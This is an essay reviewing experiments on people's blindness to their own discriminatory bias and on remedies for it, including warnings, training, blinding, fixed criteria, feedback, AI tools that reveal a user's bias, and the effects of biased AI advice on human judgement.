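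Participants who were asked to avoid a particular bias reduced it only slightly (r = 0.095). An effect of this size means that about 55% of the time, a randomly chosen person who received the request would be less biased than one who did not. The other bias, which participants had not been asked to avoid, hardly changed (r = 0.006). Giving people a long list of possible biases, or warning them about bias without naming one, did not consistently reduce bias.

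PsyPost's *People readily spot gender and race bias but often overlook discrimination* describes experiments in which people saw results biased by gender, race or attractiveness. Most of those who saw gender or race bias mentioned it unprompted, but only a small minority mentioned attractiveness when the results favoured attractive people just as strongly. Once researchers pointed out that attractive people were favoured, participants rated those results as much less fair, so they evidently thought looks should not matter but had not thought to check for this bias.

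Specific warnings are limited because somebody has to know in advance which bias is likely, and people can attend to only so many warnings. Small differences in design can also matter. Roy, Weißflog and colleagues held a contest for ways to reduce favouritism towards attractive applicants, tested 30 entries on more than 20,000 people, and found that very similar entries sometimes had different effects. The title of *Misplaced intuitions in interventions to reduce attractiveness based discrimination* (2022) suggests that people can't easily guess what will work.

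### Bias training

Organisations more often rely on training, which usually takes place long before any particular decision and covers bias in general. In a study published in 2019, Edward Chang and colleagues tested a short online course with 3,016 employees of a global organisation. The course improved attitudes but did not change behaviour among groups of employees who had been less supportive of women. It produced some changes in behaviour among groups who already strongly supported women.

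In *Behaviorally Designed Training Leads to More Diverse Hiring* (Arslan, Chang and colleagues, 2025), hiring managers at a large telecommunications and engineering firm could watch a short video about diversity while they were recruiting. The training increased the number of women and foreign nationals on shortlists, and the number of foreign nationals hired. The firm's own account, Ericsson's *What does it take to increase the diversity of our hires*, describes a five-minute video in which an executive reminded managers not to recruit people just like themselves. It also reports a 13% increase in women hired, which is not in the researchers' summary.

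Arslan and colleagues argue that ordinary diversity training fails because it comes too early and isn't specific to what people are about to do. Their results support this but don't show that managers discovered a bias in themselves. An executive had just told the managers that the firm wanted diverse teams, and they could act on that without learning anything about their own past choices. More diverse hiring also isn't quite the same as equal treatment. To show that the training reduced discrimination, researchers would need to know whether equally qualified applicants had unequal chances before the video and more equal chances after it.

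### Hiding the group

Blinding means hiding group membership from the person who makes a decision. It works even if she doesn't know she is biased, because she can't respond to information she doesn't have. If the player with twenty partners could not see their groups, her gifts could still differ by chance, but not because of group membership.

Axt and Lai (2019), in *Reducing discrimination*, compared hiding group membership with other remedies by measuring bias and noise separately. Bias is a difference in the standards a judge applies to two groups, and noise is the judge's general tendency to make mistakes. Asking people not to favour a group reduced bias but not noise. Hiding group membership eliminated bias and also reduced noise, perhaps because people had fewer distractions.

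Less noise means less discrimination even if a judge's standards stay the same, because a lenient standard matters mainly in doubtful cases and a more accurate judge has fewer of them. In the earlier experiment with attractive and unattractive faces, University of Virginia students accepted about 2.4 more attractive than unattractive applicants out of 32. If they had been twice as good at telling strong applicants from weak ones but kept the same two thresholds, the difference would have been about 1.6.

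Blinding is harder to carry out in real organisations. The best-known example comes from American orchestras, which began holding auditions behind screens. In 2000, Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse estimated that a screen made women considerably more likely to get through the preliminary round. But their estimates were imprecise, and women seemed to do worse behind a screen in the semi-final round.

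Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon found that anonymous CVs made employers in France less likely to interview applicants from minorities. The employers had volunteered for the experiment, and many had probably been giving these applicants the benefit of the doubt. An employer who knows that an applicant grew up in a poor neighbourhood with many immigrants may forgive a gap in her work history, but an anonymous CV hides her background and still shows the gap.

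People also seldom choose to blind themselves to information that could bias them. *Blinding Curiosity* (Fath, Larrick and Soll, 2022) found that they often ask for it, partly because they are curious. The bias blind spot probably adds to the problem, since a manager who thinks she is less biased than her colleagues will see more reason to blind them than herself. Some people also want the information because they intend to use it. In Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup's experiment, only those who had asked to know another player's team clearly gave outsiders less. If an organisation makes blinding voluntary, the people who need it most may therefore not choose it.

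### When ignoring the group makes decisions worse

Hagai Rabinovitch and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that ignoring gender and race can also make selection worse. This can happen when the test itself is unfair. Suppose two groups are equally able on average, but a badly worded test underrates everyone in group B by 5 points. Anna, from group A, scores 72. Bella, from group B, scores 70. The best estimate of each person's ability is

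ability = score + 5 if the person belongs to group B

which gives 72 for Anna and 75 for Bella. A blinded employer hires Anna and gets the weaker candidate. One who knows the groups, and knows about the fault in the test, hires Bella.

The employer uses group membership only to work out what the score means. She doesn't assume that one group is more able than the other, so this differs from the usual kind of statistical discrimination. To follow the rule that equally able people should have equal chances, she needs to know a candidate's group, but using it to correct the score breaks the rule that nobody should look at the group at all. Many people who say that group membership should make no difference have probably never had to choose between these two rules.

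A correction also gives a biased person an excuse, because an employer who wants to hire from her own group can easily persuade herself that the test was unfair to it. Employers should therefore base the size of the correction on evidence about the test, such as how well people from different groups who got the same score later do the job. *Designing more effective practices for reducing workplace inequality* (2020) goes further and recommends that employers replace formal evaluations that ignore identity with practices that take it into account.

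Blinding can also hide a distinction someone is prepared to defend. If players in a bargaining game can't see which partners are labeled as AI, the label can't lower their offers. But a player who believes software has no claim to the money also can't act on that belief, and she may reasonably object. Researchers and employers need to settle which differences are legitimate before they decide what to hide.

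### Criteria fixed in advance

Committing to criteria beforehand also limits the effect of unnoticed bias. Suppose a manager decides, before she sees any applicants, that a degree will count for 60% and experience for 40%, then scores each applicant on both and adds up the points. She can no longer give more weight to the degree when a man has the better one and more weight to experience when he has more experience.

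Uhlmann and Cohen found that such a commitment removed the preference for a male police chief, but this supports the remedy only modestly because the preference itself did not replicate. The reasoning behind the remedy doesn't depend on that experiment, but estimating how much difference it makes in practice requires better evidence.

A rule that people apply in their heads is not enough to prevent bias. The Virginia students who judged honour society applicants also had fixed criteria, four equally weighted qualifications, but still favoured applicants with attractive faces. Anyone who had put the four numbers on a common scale and added them up would have made no mistakes and shown no bias. The students instead formed an overall impression, which the face could influence.

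Written scores can't remove every bias. A manager who knows that most of the men have degrees and most of the women have experience may choose weights that favour one group. She may also give a man 8 out of 10 for leadership and a woman with the same record 6. Fixed weights don't prevent uneven scoring, but it can help if somebody else removes the names before she scores the applications. If she sets the weights first and then scores anonymous files, she has few chances left to favour anyone, intentionally or not.

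### Awareness, or a decision that doesn't need it

Feedback can work only if the person reads it, believes that it applies to her, remembers it when she next makes a decision, and then adjusts by the right amount.

Many people don't believe feedback about their own bias. Alesina and colleagues cite research in which people who received their implicit test results reacted defensively, for instance by questioning the test. Some of that scepticism is justified, since the test is a poor predictor of how a particular person behaves. But people who want to reject feedback will usually find something wrong with it, and the men at Girona may have gone further and rebelled against it.

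People who accept the feedback can overcorrect. After the Italian teachers got their results, the gap between Italian and immigrant students' grades shrank by 0.35 points, or by about 0.23 when Alesina and colleagues converted it to the scale of end-of-year grades. In earlier end-of-year grades, immigrants had scored only 0.10 to 0.14 points lower than Italians with the same standardised test scores. The comparison is rough, because teachers grade differently in the two semesters and the standardised tests may miss things that teachers see. Still, the researchers acknowledge that some teachers may have ended up favouring immigrants. A teacher who learns that her bias is "moderate" can't work out from that how many points to adjust her grades by.

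Overcorrection can be invisible in an average. Take the 1,000 players of whom 300 gave insiders 2 units more than outsiders and 700 treated both groups equally. Suppose all of them learn that players favour insiders by 0.6 units on average, and everyone responds by giving outsiders 0.6 more. The 300 biased players still favour insiders, by 1.4 units, while the 700 fair ones now favour outsiders by 0.6. The new average gap is

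0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0

A researcher would report that the bias had disappeared, although every player now treats the groups differently. The same could be true of the basketball referees, whose average bias fell to zero. If the experimenter had hidden group membership instead, the 300 would have had no group information to act on, and the 700 would have carried on as before.

Group membership can't always be hidden, and then the only option is to make people aware of their bias. A referee has to see the players, and a teacher who gives an oral exam knows who is speaking. Hiding group membership also keeps people from learning about their own bias. Someone who can't see her partners' groups will treat them alike and go on believing she is fair, but she may favour insiders again as soon as she can see who they are.

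## AI tools that show people their own bias

An algorithm trained on someone's choices will usually reproduce the patterns in them, including a bias she hasn't noticed. She can then examine the algorithm's choices much as she would a stranger's. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024) found that participants saw more bias in decisions they thought an algorithm had made than in their own, even when the decisions were the same.

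More than 6,000 people took part in the nine experiments. Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* describes the first, in which participants rated how likely they were to rent various fictional Airbnb listings. Each listing showed a star rating and the host's name, which was distinctively white or distinctively African American. The researchers then explained how a host's race might bias such ratings, showed each participant a set of ratings, and asked how likely it was, from 1 to 7, that bias had influenced them. Participants saw one of these:

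- their own ratings, labelled as their own
- their own ratings, labelled as an algorithm's
- their own ratings, labelled as another person's
- the ratings of a real algorithm trained on their preferences

Participants saw more bias in ratings when they thought the ratings came from an algorithm or from someone else. Relabelling a participant's own ratings was enough to produce this effect, so it can't be due entirely to a real algorithm smoothing out random variation, although smoothing can make a bias easier to see.

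The result was similar in experiments on gender, age and attractiveness, some of which used profiles of drivers. It also held when participants belonged to the disadvantaged group, and when they could earn a cash bonus for matching the answer of another participant who had seen the same decisions. The bonus gave people a reason to report what they really saw, although it rewarded agreement rather than accuracy.

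In Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, Morewedge offers two explanations for why people see more bias in an algorithm than in themselves. One is the introspection illusion. People can't look inside an algorithm for biased thoughts, so they have to judge it by what it did. The other is that bias in an algorithm is less threatening to admit. Participants with the largest bias blind spots were also the most likely to see more bias in the algorithm than in themselves.

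Participants thought star ratings influenced their own decisions about as much as the algorithm's. In *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own* (Advanced Science News, 2024), Morewedge attributes this to self-protection, since nobody minds admitting that they prefer a five-star rental. But the introspection illusion predicts the same result, because people probably remember looking at the stars, while a host's name could have influenced them without their thinking about it.

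### Whether people see the bias accurately

People who see more bias may not be judging it more accurately. Participants had just read that race can bias such ratings, so even someone who had treated all the hosts alike might have suspected bias in an algorithm with the same ratings. Participants saw about as much bias in other people's decisions as in the algorithm's, so they did not seem to distrust algorithms in particular, but they may have been too suspicious of both. A stronger test would compare people whose ratings were biased with people whose ratings weren't. If the algorithm label makes people more accurate, it should lead mainly the first group to see more bias.

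In the last experiment, participants could correct their own earlier ratings, but the researchers told some of them that an algorithm had made the ratings. Those participants made more corrections than the others, and their final ratings were less biased.

These corrections are useful if the corrected ratings are the ones that count, but it is less clear whether participants learned anything about themselves. Morewedge notes that people blame the algorithm even though it learned from human decisions, so someone could correct the algorithm's ratings and still believe that her own were fair. A tool could address this by showing her, after she has judged the algorithm's ratings, that they match her own. The experiment also measured corrections to old ratings, not whether participants treated the next set of hosts more equally.

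Users may also need to know which bias to look for. The Airbnb participants knew, but *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a hiring experiment with 260 people, found that about 60% of those who saw a biased algorithm's results did not notice the bias.

### An audit of a person's own decisions

In *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People*, Yang, Yamashita and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that analyses a person's decisions and suggests how to make them fairer. They recruited people through a crowdsourcing site, and each person judged 100 profiles. Most played a landlord predicting which prospective tenants had high incomes, and the rest predicted which loan applicants were a high credit risk. The instructions asked them to select equal proportions of white and non-white people, or of men and women. Only people who had favoured white or male profiles by about 3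 percentage points or more could continue, and 99 took part in the main experiment.

About half of them received plain numbers, for example that they had predicted high incomes for 25.4% of white people and 12.2% of non-white people. The others also received guidance from an AI system, which worked in four steps:

1. A statistical model estimated how much weight the participant gave to each attribute, such as education or occupation.
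2. A second model changed those weights so that both groups would get favourable decisions at similar rates.
3. The system selected five of the participant's past decisions that seemed most useful for teaching, and showed the fairer answer for each.
4. A chart displayed the participant's estimated criteria next to the fairer ones.

Participants received five rounds of feedback, judging 20 profiles after each, and then judged a final 100. Many people in both groups ended with smaller gaps, but the AI guidance did not reduce bias significantly more than the plain numbers did.

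Some of the improvement would probably have happened without any feedback. If a participant predicts high incomes for about 20% of 100 tenants, the standard error of the gap between white and non-white tenants is about 8 points. A fair participant would therefore favour white tenants by at least 3 points about 36% of the time by chance, and would probably show a smaller gap on the next test. Every participant received some kind of feedback, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from the feedback.

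The AI guidance made people less confident that their decisions were fair. Of the 49 people who received it, 19 described a specific bias in their criteria, compared with 3 of the 50 who saw only numbers. One participant came close to reporting a fairness blind spot first-hand, writing "I thought I was making fair decisions" and describing realising that they had been biased without knowing it.

But the system's account of a person's criteria could also be wrong. When a model estimates the influence of about a dozen attributes from 100 decisions, chance patterns can easily look like preferences. One participant could not understand why the chart highlighted attributes they had not focused on. Those attributes may have influenced the participant unnoticed, or the model may have been wrong. If the chart is wrong, someone who trusts it may admit to a bias they don't have.

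Fourteen of those who saw only the numbers objected to the idea of fairness behind them. One argued that anyone who can afford the rent should get a favourable decision, and that nobody should adjust the proportions by race. Both ideas of fairness could be satisfied in this experiment because the researchers had chosen profiles with equal shares of high earners in each group. In real decisions they can conflict, since a landlord who applies the same income requirement to everybody may accept different proportions of two groups. A tool that looks for fairness blind spots should therefore ask for the user's principle first, as the stepwise interview does.

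Hiring algorithms are easier to audit for bias than people. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a tool that tests how an algorithm's score would change if the applicant's protected characteristics were different. It reports the bias in points, marks the decisions that would have changed, and explains why. Nobody can run the same test on a manager, because she would remember the application the second time. A program could run it on a model of the manager, but the result would depend on how well the model matched her decisions. The researchers have not yet tested whether the tool's explanations change what human reviewers decide.

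Other tools encourage self-reflection but have little to do with discrimination. *Algorithmic Mirror* (2025), for example, gives YouTube users a map of their data and of what an algorithm might infer from it.

A language model could also ask people to justify each choice, though nobody seems to have published a trial of this as a way to reveal discrimination. One justification would probably reveal little, but a program that saved a manager's answers could show her explanations for similar choices side by side, along with the applicants she rejected each time.

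### Practising on an AI character

People can also practise recognising bias in conversation. *I followed what felt right, not what I was told* (Taheri, El Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of ableism, prejudice or discrimination against disabled people. The 160 participants read short scenes, half of them ableist. In one ableist scene, someone speaks to a disabled colleague as if to a child. Participants used seven-point scales to rate how the disabled person would feel and whether that person would consider the interaction a standard social experience. Five days later, they completed one of four kinds of training and rated new scenes.

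One group read a seven-page text about subtle slights and took quizzes. The other three groups chatted with Alex, a disabled character whose replies were generated by the language model GPT-4o. Two of these groups also had an AI coach, one inclusive and one biased, that privately suggested what to say next. At a party, the inclusive coach might suggest asking Alex whether he had been enjoying himself, while the biased coach might suggest asking whether his disability made the party harder to enjoy.

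The table shows how much the average rating of the disabled person's feelings changed. A lower rating means participants thought the person would feel worse.

| Training | Ableist scenes | Neutral scenes | All scenes | Gap between neutral and ableist scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biased coach** | −0.74 | −0.07 | −0.41 | +0.67 |
| **Inclusive coach** | −0.28 | +0.20 | −0.04 | +0.48 |
| **Conversation without a coach** | −0.24 | +0.15 | −0.05 | +0.39 |
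| **Reading** | −0.58 | −0.20 | −0.29 | +0.38 |

The biased coach helped people the most in telling ableist scenes from neutral ones, but it also made their ratings the most negative overall. Nearly all of that change came from the ableist scenes, where more negative ratings were the aim. The reading group also became more negative about neutral scenes. Its ratings of whether an interaction was standard fell almost equally for ableist and neutral scenes (0.29 and 0.26), so the group had become more suspicious without getting better at telling the two apart.

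Taheri and colleagues conclude that conversation generally works better than reading. On the question about feelings, they report a significant advantage even for conversation without a coach, but the average improvements of 0.39 and 0.38 are far too close to support that claim. The evidence for the biased coach is stronger. Participants often rejected its suggestions as inappropriate, and deciding what was wrong with them may have been good practice. Participants may also simply have learned from the examples. Offering such a coach to the public would still be risky because some users might follow its advice.

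The second round of ratings came straight after the training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts. Only 160 of the 302 people who started were in the final analysis.

A more basic limitation is that participants judged other people's behaviour in written scenes. People with a bias blind spot already find bias easier to see in others, and someone could become very good at spotting condescension in these scenes and still talk down to a disabled colleague. The chats would allow a better test because participants wrote their own replies. Researchers could ask them whether they had said anything condescending, then compare their answers with disabled readers' judgements.

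### Fairness explanations in parole decisions

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, showed people an AI system's supposed bias while they used its advice. The 48 participants, equal numbers of Black and white men and women in the United States, decided whether to grant parole to people with varying criminal records. The researchers based the profiles on real court data but combined each criminal history with both races and both sexes, so race and sex did not predict who would reoffend.

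Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with both a recommendation and a fairness explanation. The explanation was a chart in which a dashed line marked the size and direction of the AI's bias, and bars showed how much each piece of information contributed to that bias. Participants could also open a note about the consequences. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the biases, and the chart contained nothing about the participant's own decisions.

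For each participant, Daish and colleagues calculated how differently they had treated the two races and the two sexes. These are the average gaps in percentage points, with a calculation for comparison in the last row:

| Difference between groups | Alone | With AI recommendation | With fairness explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Parole denied, by race** | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| **Parole denied, by sex** | 22.9 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
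| **Parole denied to people who did not reoffend, by race** | 39.6 | 19.8 | 17.0 |
| **Accuracy, by race** | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| **Parole denied, if decided by coin toss** | 27.3 | 19.6 | 14.0 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations made people's decisions fairer. The racial gap in denials fell by nearly half compared with decisions people made alone, and most other gaps also fell significantly.

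The last row suggests a simpler explanation. The researchers ignored the direction of each person's gap so that one participant's bias towards white candidates would not cancel out another's bias towards Black candidates. Luck can therefore only add to the average gap, and it adds more when there are fewer decisions. Someone who tossed a coin for each of eight candidates, four Black and four white, would show an average racial gap of 27.3 points, or 14.0 points with 32 candidates. The racial gaps in denials are almost exactly what coin tosses would produce, and the gaps by sex are slightly smaller.

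Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the experiment and concluded that the different numbers of decisions would not matter, which is hard to reconcile with the calculation above. They could check by comparing the same number of decisions from each condition. Until someone does, the experiment provides little evidence that fairness explanations reduce discrimination.

The explanations also lowered the system's score on a 100-point usability scale, from 72.8 with recommendations alone to 65.2. Participants correctly identified the size of the AI's bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. Daish and colleagues, citing Celiktutan and colleagues, suggest that people may be more willing to counteract a bias that is not their own. Even if so, people can correct for an AI's bias without discovering any of their own.

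### How many choices a personal warning needs

Luck causes the same problem for any tool that warns people about their own decisions. Suppose a program monitors players who divide money, and warns them when they seem to favour their own group. The number of choices it needs for each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / g)²

where s is the ordinary variation from one choice to the next and g is the player's true gap. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% level for false alarms, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With a variation of 1 unit and a gap of 0.6 units, this comes to

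n = 2 × 7.84 × (1 / 0.6)² ≈ 44

so the program needs 88 choices altogether. A gap half as large would require four times as many.

The program misses more biased people when it has fewer choices to analyse. In the next table, 300 of 1,000 users favour their own group by 0.6 units and the other 700 treat both groups alike. The program warns only about favouritism towards a person's own group, so it wrongly warns 2.5% of the fair users, half the usual 5%.

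| Choices per group | Biased users warned | Biased users missed | Fair users warned | Share of warnings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 80 | 220 | 18 | 18% |
| **20** | 143 | 157 | 18 | 11% |
| **44** | 241 | 59 | 18 | 7% |
| **100** | 297 | 3 | 18 | 6% |

A program with ten choices per group could catch more biased users by lowering its threshold for a warning. If it warned everyone whose gap exceeded 0.3 units, it would catch about 225 of the 300 biased users, but it would also flag about 176 fair users, so 44% of its warnings would be wrong.

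False warnings also make up a larger share of all warnings when bias is rare. If only 50 of the 1,000 users were biased, a program that kept to the usual standard with ten choices per group would correctly warn roughly 13 people and wrongly warn roughly 24. Even with 44 choices per group, more than a third of its warnings would be wrong.

Short records also exaggerate the bias of the people who get a warning. With ten choices per group, a gap must reach about 0.88 units to meet the usual standard, so every biased user who gets a warning has a recorded gap larger than her true gap of 0.6. On average, the program would show these users a gap of 1.15, nearly twice the true figure, and anyone who corrected for the full amount would start favouring outsiders. With 44 choices per group, the average would be 0.67, much closer to the true gap.

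Repeated checks increase false alarms. If a program tests a fair user's new choices every month, she has about a 26% chance of at least one false warning in a year. If it checks five characteristics separately, such as race, sex and age, the chance rises to about 78%. A program can avoid this by requiring stronger evidence each time, but then it needs more choices to detect real bias.

Many important decisions are yes-or-no choices, which provide less information than decisions about sums of money. Suppose a manager shortlists 50% of equally qualified applicants from one group and 40% from another. A program would need data on nearly 400 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. A manager who hires three people a year will never produce such a record, but someone who marks essays or approves small loans might do so fairly quickly.

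The calculation also assumes that the groups don't differ in any other way that matters, which may not be true. Adding fictitious applications with randomly assigned names would help, but the employer would have to either tell managers in advance or deceive them. Managers who know about the test may behave better while it lasts.

Pooling decisions from a whole department can provide enough data to detect bias. Morewedge points to a hiring algorithm that Amazon tested in 2015 and soon abandoned because it favoured men's résumés, and argues that it had learned the bias of Amazon's managers. It might also have learned from a shortage of female applicants, so the case isn't clear evidence of the managers' bias. Pooled results also don't show whether any particular manager is biased. If she has a bias blind spot, she will probably assume that her colleagues are responsible.

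The program could instead use the pooled data to interpret each person's record, as Kline and Walters did with employers. If a manager's colleagues rarely discriminate, the program should treat a large gap in her short record as probably luck. This reduces false accusations, but a manager who is biased may go unnoticed because her colleagues are fair.

### Privacy and pressure

A program that collects enough decisions to give a reliable warning also creates a detailed record of how someone treats people. *SocialLM* (2025), which uses language models to rate how clinicians communicate with patients, acknowledges that administrators could misuse such tools for surveillance. The record also includes information about people who never asked for feedback. To check whether a doctor treats patients differently by race, a program has to know or guess each patient's race, and it may also need to analyse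 what patients told the doctor.

Disciplining people for bias requires stronger evidence than privately warning them about it. Even if 18% of warnings are wrong, a user can still benefit from a private message suggesting she review her decisions. An employer who punished everyone who received one would punish many innocent people. Users who expect their employer to read the results also have a reason to make their numbers look equal, whether or not they have learned anything.

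People may follow an AI system's advice for poor reasons even when no employer is watching. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a few participants accepted the guidance simply because it came from an AI or because they were unsure of themselves. Others followed it while doubting parts of it. One felt "strongly armed by AI", apparently meaning strong-armed, and another suspected that the system's highly educated builders had given it a biased idea of impartiality. Some also had a financial reason to comply, because participants could earn a bonus equal to their basic pay for the main experiment if they were accurate and fair enough.

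Many participants who saw only numbers adjusted how many people they picked from each group without changing how they judged anyone. Yang and colleagues also observed people overcorrecting, because their system showed them which way to adjust their decisions but not how far.

A person could use such a tool more safely if she kept the results private, saw how often a fair person would show the same gap, and could check the decisions that produced it. She would still struggle to judge how much the tool had influenced her. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that people underestimate the influence of a biased algorithm.

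## Biased AI advice and the people who check it

A manager with no preference between two groups can still treat them unequally if she follows biased advice. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act relies on people like her to prevent this, by requiring human oversight of high-risk systems such as hiring tools. Under an amendment described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), that duty will not apply before December 2027. Oversight can fail if the manager does not notice the bias, or if she notices it and goes along with it.

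### Recruiters and bankers with a discriminatory adviser

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested human oversight of AI advice with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much to repay a lender in a trust game. They trained AI models to predict how well each applicant would do. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

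Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third decided alone, a third saw the fair AI's grades and a third saw the generic AI's. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans. With the generic AI, professionals favoured men and discriminated against Italians. They followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, so human oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

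However, they followed neither AI closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, or 6.6 times in 12 such pairs, compared with 6 from tossing a coin. A professional looking back over her own choices could hardly notice so small a difference.

Users of the generic AI knew it was biased, because the researchers had told them that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed the grade for each characteristic, such as two pluses for a man and two minuses for a woman. Users also had a reason to accept the advice, since most professionals would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. A banker who chose a man because the AI predicted that he would repay more was discriminating statistically. If she knew this and wanted the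 money, she made a conscious trade-off.

Many professionals also had open preferences. Before making any choices, they said how much each characteristic mattered to them and which type of applicant they favoured. Both Italians and Germans tended to prefer their compatriots. These preferences predicted their choices about equally well whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. People who say they prefer their compatriots and then choose them do not have a fairness blind spot.

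The professionals most likely to have a blind spot are those who called gender irrelevant, used the generic AI and still shifted towards men. The published results do not report on this group separately. Gaudeul and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could check whether these professionals shifted. Showing a blind spot would also require knowing whether the professionals thought the advice had affected them.

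The researchers also held interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers from the experiment. These participants distinguished their own biases from those of their employer and of society. When their view of fairness conflicted with their company's interests, they put the company first, because they saw representing it as their job. They were not willing to challenge its guidelines. This trade-off is also conscious, since they could describe both sides. However, thirteen volunteers can't show how common the attitude is, and nobody in the experiment was choosing on behalf of a real employer.

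Participants also thought they were better than an AI at judging applicants' "soft" qualities and individual circumstances, and wanted more guidance on when to override it. Their confidence may be justified, but soft qualities also provide an innocent explanation for almost any choice. A recruiter who overrides a fair AI because a compatriot "came across well" may not know whether nationality affected that impression.

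Advice had a much larger effect in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), an experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues. Their 528 participants screened applicants for 16 occupations, some with simulated AI recommendations that favoured a racial group. Participants chose applicants of different races at similar rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice, but chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time when the advice was biased. In some conditions, the advice influenced even people who considered it poor or unimportant. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study may have followed the AI less partly because they were given an explicit warning, but the tasks differed in many other ways.

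### How biased AI changes people's own judgement

In both experiments, participants could see the advice when they chose. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot also looked at judgements people made before seeing the AI's answer.

Glickman and Sharot first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these answers. It classified 65% of new sets as "more sad", exaggerating the bias.

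It did so because people's answers were inconsistent. Suppose that 53% of the answers are "more sad" but that they have nothing to do with the faces. A program that answers "more sad" at random 53% of the time will match

0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 50.2%

of them, while a program that always answers "more sad" will match 53%. When Glickman and Sharot trained the program on random answers with this slight imbalance, it did classify every set as "more sad". When they used accurate answers with the same imbalance, its bias stayed at 3%.

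Managers' decisions about borderline applicants are often inconsistent too, so a program trained on them could turn a slight preference into a strong one. This also makes it harder to use algorithms to reveal people's biases, because someone who looks at an algorithm trained on her own choices may see more bias than she has.

New participants then judged the faces, saw another answer and decided whether to change their own. The researchers varied both where these answers came from and where participants thought they came from. The table shows how often participants answered "more sad" before they saw the other answer.

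| Real source | Source participants were told | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| **AI** | Human | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| **Humans** | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |

A fourth group saw human answers, correctly described as human, and showed no clear change. So people learned the bias partly because the AI was more biased than the humans, and partly because they believed they were dealing with an AI. When an answer disagreed with theirs, they switched to it 33% of the time if it came from the AI and 11% if it came from another person. The AI label made people more willing to accept an answer here, even though it led them to offer a partner less money in the bargaining game, so the same person might respect an AI's judgement and still think the AI deserves less.

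The evidence about awareness comes from a different task, in which 120 people estimated the percentage of dots moving to the right. They worked with three algorithms, one accurate, one noisy and one that overestimated the percentage by about 25 points. People's own estimates were about 2 points higher after they worked with the biased algorithm than before. They reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one (d = 0.57), though the two had influenced them equally by Glickman and Sharot's measure.

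This shows that people underestimated the biased algorithm's influence relative to the accurate one's, not that they thought it had none. The comparison is somewhat awkward because the researchers measured the biased algorithm's influence by how much bias it added and the accurate one's by how much error it removed. The result also didn't involve anyone's group membership, so it supports only one part of the case for a fairness blind spot.

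Glickman and Sharot tested social judgements in another experiment, with 100 people. Participants saw six faces at a time, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. Some then looked at pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator. Of these pictures, 85% showed white men. Afterwards, this group picked white men 38% of the time, up from 32%. People who had looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

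The researchers do not report whether these participants noticed the change. Guessing who has a job is also different from deciding who should get it. A participant might think she had learned something about financial managers from the pictures and still believe that race should make no difference in hiring. But her new expectation could also affect which applicants look suitable to her.

Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI* reports that people can carry an algorithm's bias into judgements they make after they stop using it. If so, staff may keep discriminating after their employer abandons a biased tool.

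### What people teach the systems they train

People can also change their behaviour because they know an AI is learning from them. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people respond to offers in the ultimatum game. Each person considered 24 proposed splits of $10, half from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told about half the participants that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session.

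Those participants rejected more of the unfair offers, which gave them $3 or less, but not more of the fair ones. They gave up money to teach the AI to be fair. In a second experiment, people did the same even though only others would get offers from the AI later, so they were not just hoping for better offers themselves.

Across five studies, Treiman and colleagues found that people behave differently when they train AI (*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, 2024). WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* reports that the change persisted after participants learned that the training had ended.

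These results are encouraging, since people seem to care about what an AI learns, but people can deliberately teach it only the principles they have in mind. In Kubota and Phelps's experiment, participants accepted more offers from white proposers than from Black ones. An AI trained on those answers could learn to hold Black proposers to a stricter standard. If race also affects which offers look unfair, a responder who tried harder to teach fairness might reject even more offers from Black proposers and make the AI more biased.

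The direction of such a bias is hard to predict. Treiman and colleagues mention earlier research in which people rejected more offers from members of their own group than from outsiders, perhaps because they expected better of their own group. An AI trained on those decisions would learn to be stricter with insiders.

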